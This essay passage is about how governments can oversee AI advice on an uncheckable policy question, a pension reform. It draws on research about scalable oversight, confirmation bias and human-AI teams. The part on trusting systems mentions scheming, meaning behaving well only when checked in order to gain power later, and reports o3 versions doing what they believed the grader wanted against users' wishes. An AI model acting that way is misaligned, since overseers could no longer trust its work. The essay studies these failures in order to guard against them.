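The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a similar problem in his 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Some of it is experimental, but conceptual alignment research includes arguments about how future systems might fail, and experts often disagree about which arguments are good. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work directly from evaluating the process that produced it. When people can't judge the work well, they have to rely more on the process, including how the system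 was trained and how it performs on tasks they can check.

Extending trust in a system from testable questions to untestable ones assumes that both require the same abilities and that the system uses those abilities in the same way for both.

Research on easy-to-hard generalization gives some support to the first assumption. Yin and colleagues explain that this approach trains evaluators on easier problems, then uses them to supervise work on harder ones. It depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce. But researchers can test it only on hard problems whose answers they know, such as those in mathematics, so the evidence applies better to difficult calculations than to pension reform. Elasky and colleagues likewise say it is an untested hypothesis that their debate results transfer to areas without automatic checks. Abilities don't always carry over even between closely related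 tasks. For example, AI models that outscored virologists on written tests gave beginners no clear advantage in a laboratory.

The second assumption fails if a system behaves differently when nobody can check its work. The 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues mentions the possibility of scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training in order to gain power later. If a trustworthy system passes 99% of visible tests, a system that behaves well only when people can check its work would also pass 99%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1, and a million more passes would not help distinguish the two systems. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously, since successive versions of o3 increasingly did what they believed their grader wanted, even when users wanted something else.

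A better test uses questions that appear uncheckable but whose answers the overseer knows. For example, the government could ask about a foreign pension reform for which a research team has unpublished results. Suppose a trustworthy system answers 90% of such questions correctly and an untrustworthy one 60%. Ten correct answers in a row would be about 58 times as likely to come from the trustworthy system as from the untrustworthy one, if both were equally likely beforehand. The test works only if the system can't distinguish these questions from ordinary requests.

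### Checkers who have already seen the answer

Human overseers have biases of their own, but an early experiment made supervising AI look fairly easy. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalyzed the conversations. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right, and those who sent no messages did best. Part of the original gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy would add nothing once the model knew everything the people did.

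Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that its answers were usually right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

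When GPT-4 was wrong, participants on average became more confident in its answer after doing the research. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. Such a failure can justify only a small increase in confidence. If 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, finding none has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 70, or about 1.4. That would raise a 75% probability that the answer is right to only about 80%.

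The participants were not specialists, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but government officials could easily make the same mistake. They should write down their own estimates before seeing the AI's recommendation, and someone who hasn't seen it should argue for the main alternative. An extended version of the study, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), offers some support for considering both sides. In another experiment, showing people arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, though not overall.

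### Combining human and AI judgment

The extended version also summarizes a review of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding people usually made the results worse when the AI system was better than they were, but the combination usually beat both when the people were better.

The case for combining human and AI judgment therefore depends on people contributing something the AI system lacks. In the pension example, benefit officers may know how claimants respond to new rules, and citizens are the source of the values the reform is supposed to serve. An AI system might predict those values well, but people would still have to confirm its predictions.

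Dividing the work by claim is probably better than having officials and AI systems discuss the whole recommendation until they agree. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people read a debate and then discussed it with two AI models. Their accuracy rose only from 54% to 57%, which could easily be due to chance.

### What an overseer can claim

After using these methods, an overseer still can't say that the pension advice is right. A more defensible report to parliament might contain the following:

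- A second team reproduced the budget calculation, and three foreign reforms raised employment in the affected age group by 8 to 15 percentage points.
- In one of those countries, disability claims rose sharply. Neither side in the AI debate could explain why, and a labor economist considers that country the most similar.
- The forecasters give a 55% chance that the reform will save at least 1% of national income a year. Nobody will ever be able to compare the result with what would have happened without it, and the forecasters' records cover only shorter-term questions.
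- The evidence can't settle whether the saving justifies a later retirement for manual workers. Parliament has to decide that.

The report should also limit how the government uses the advice. Suppose parliament considers a failed reform twice as bad as missing a successful one. The earlier rule then requires a probability of at least 67%, so 55% is not enough to justify raising the age to 69. It may be enough to justify first raising it to 67, with an exemption for people who have done heavy manual work, provided the government can reverse the change cheaply and agrees beforehand to stop if disability claims rise by more than a set amount.
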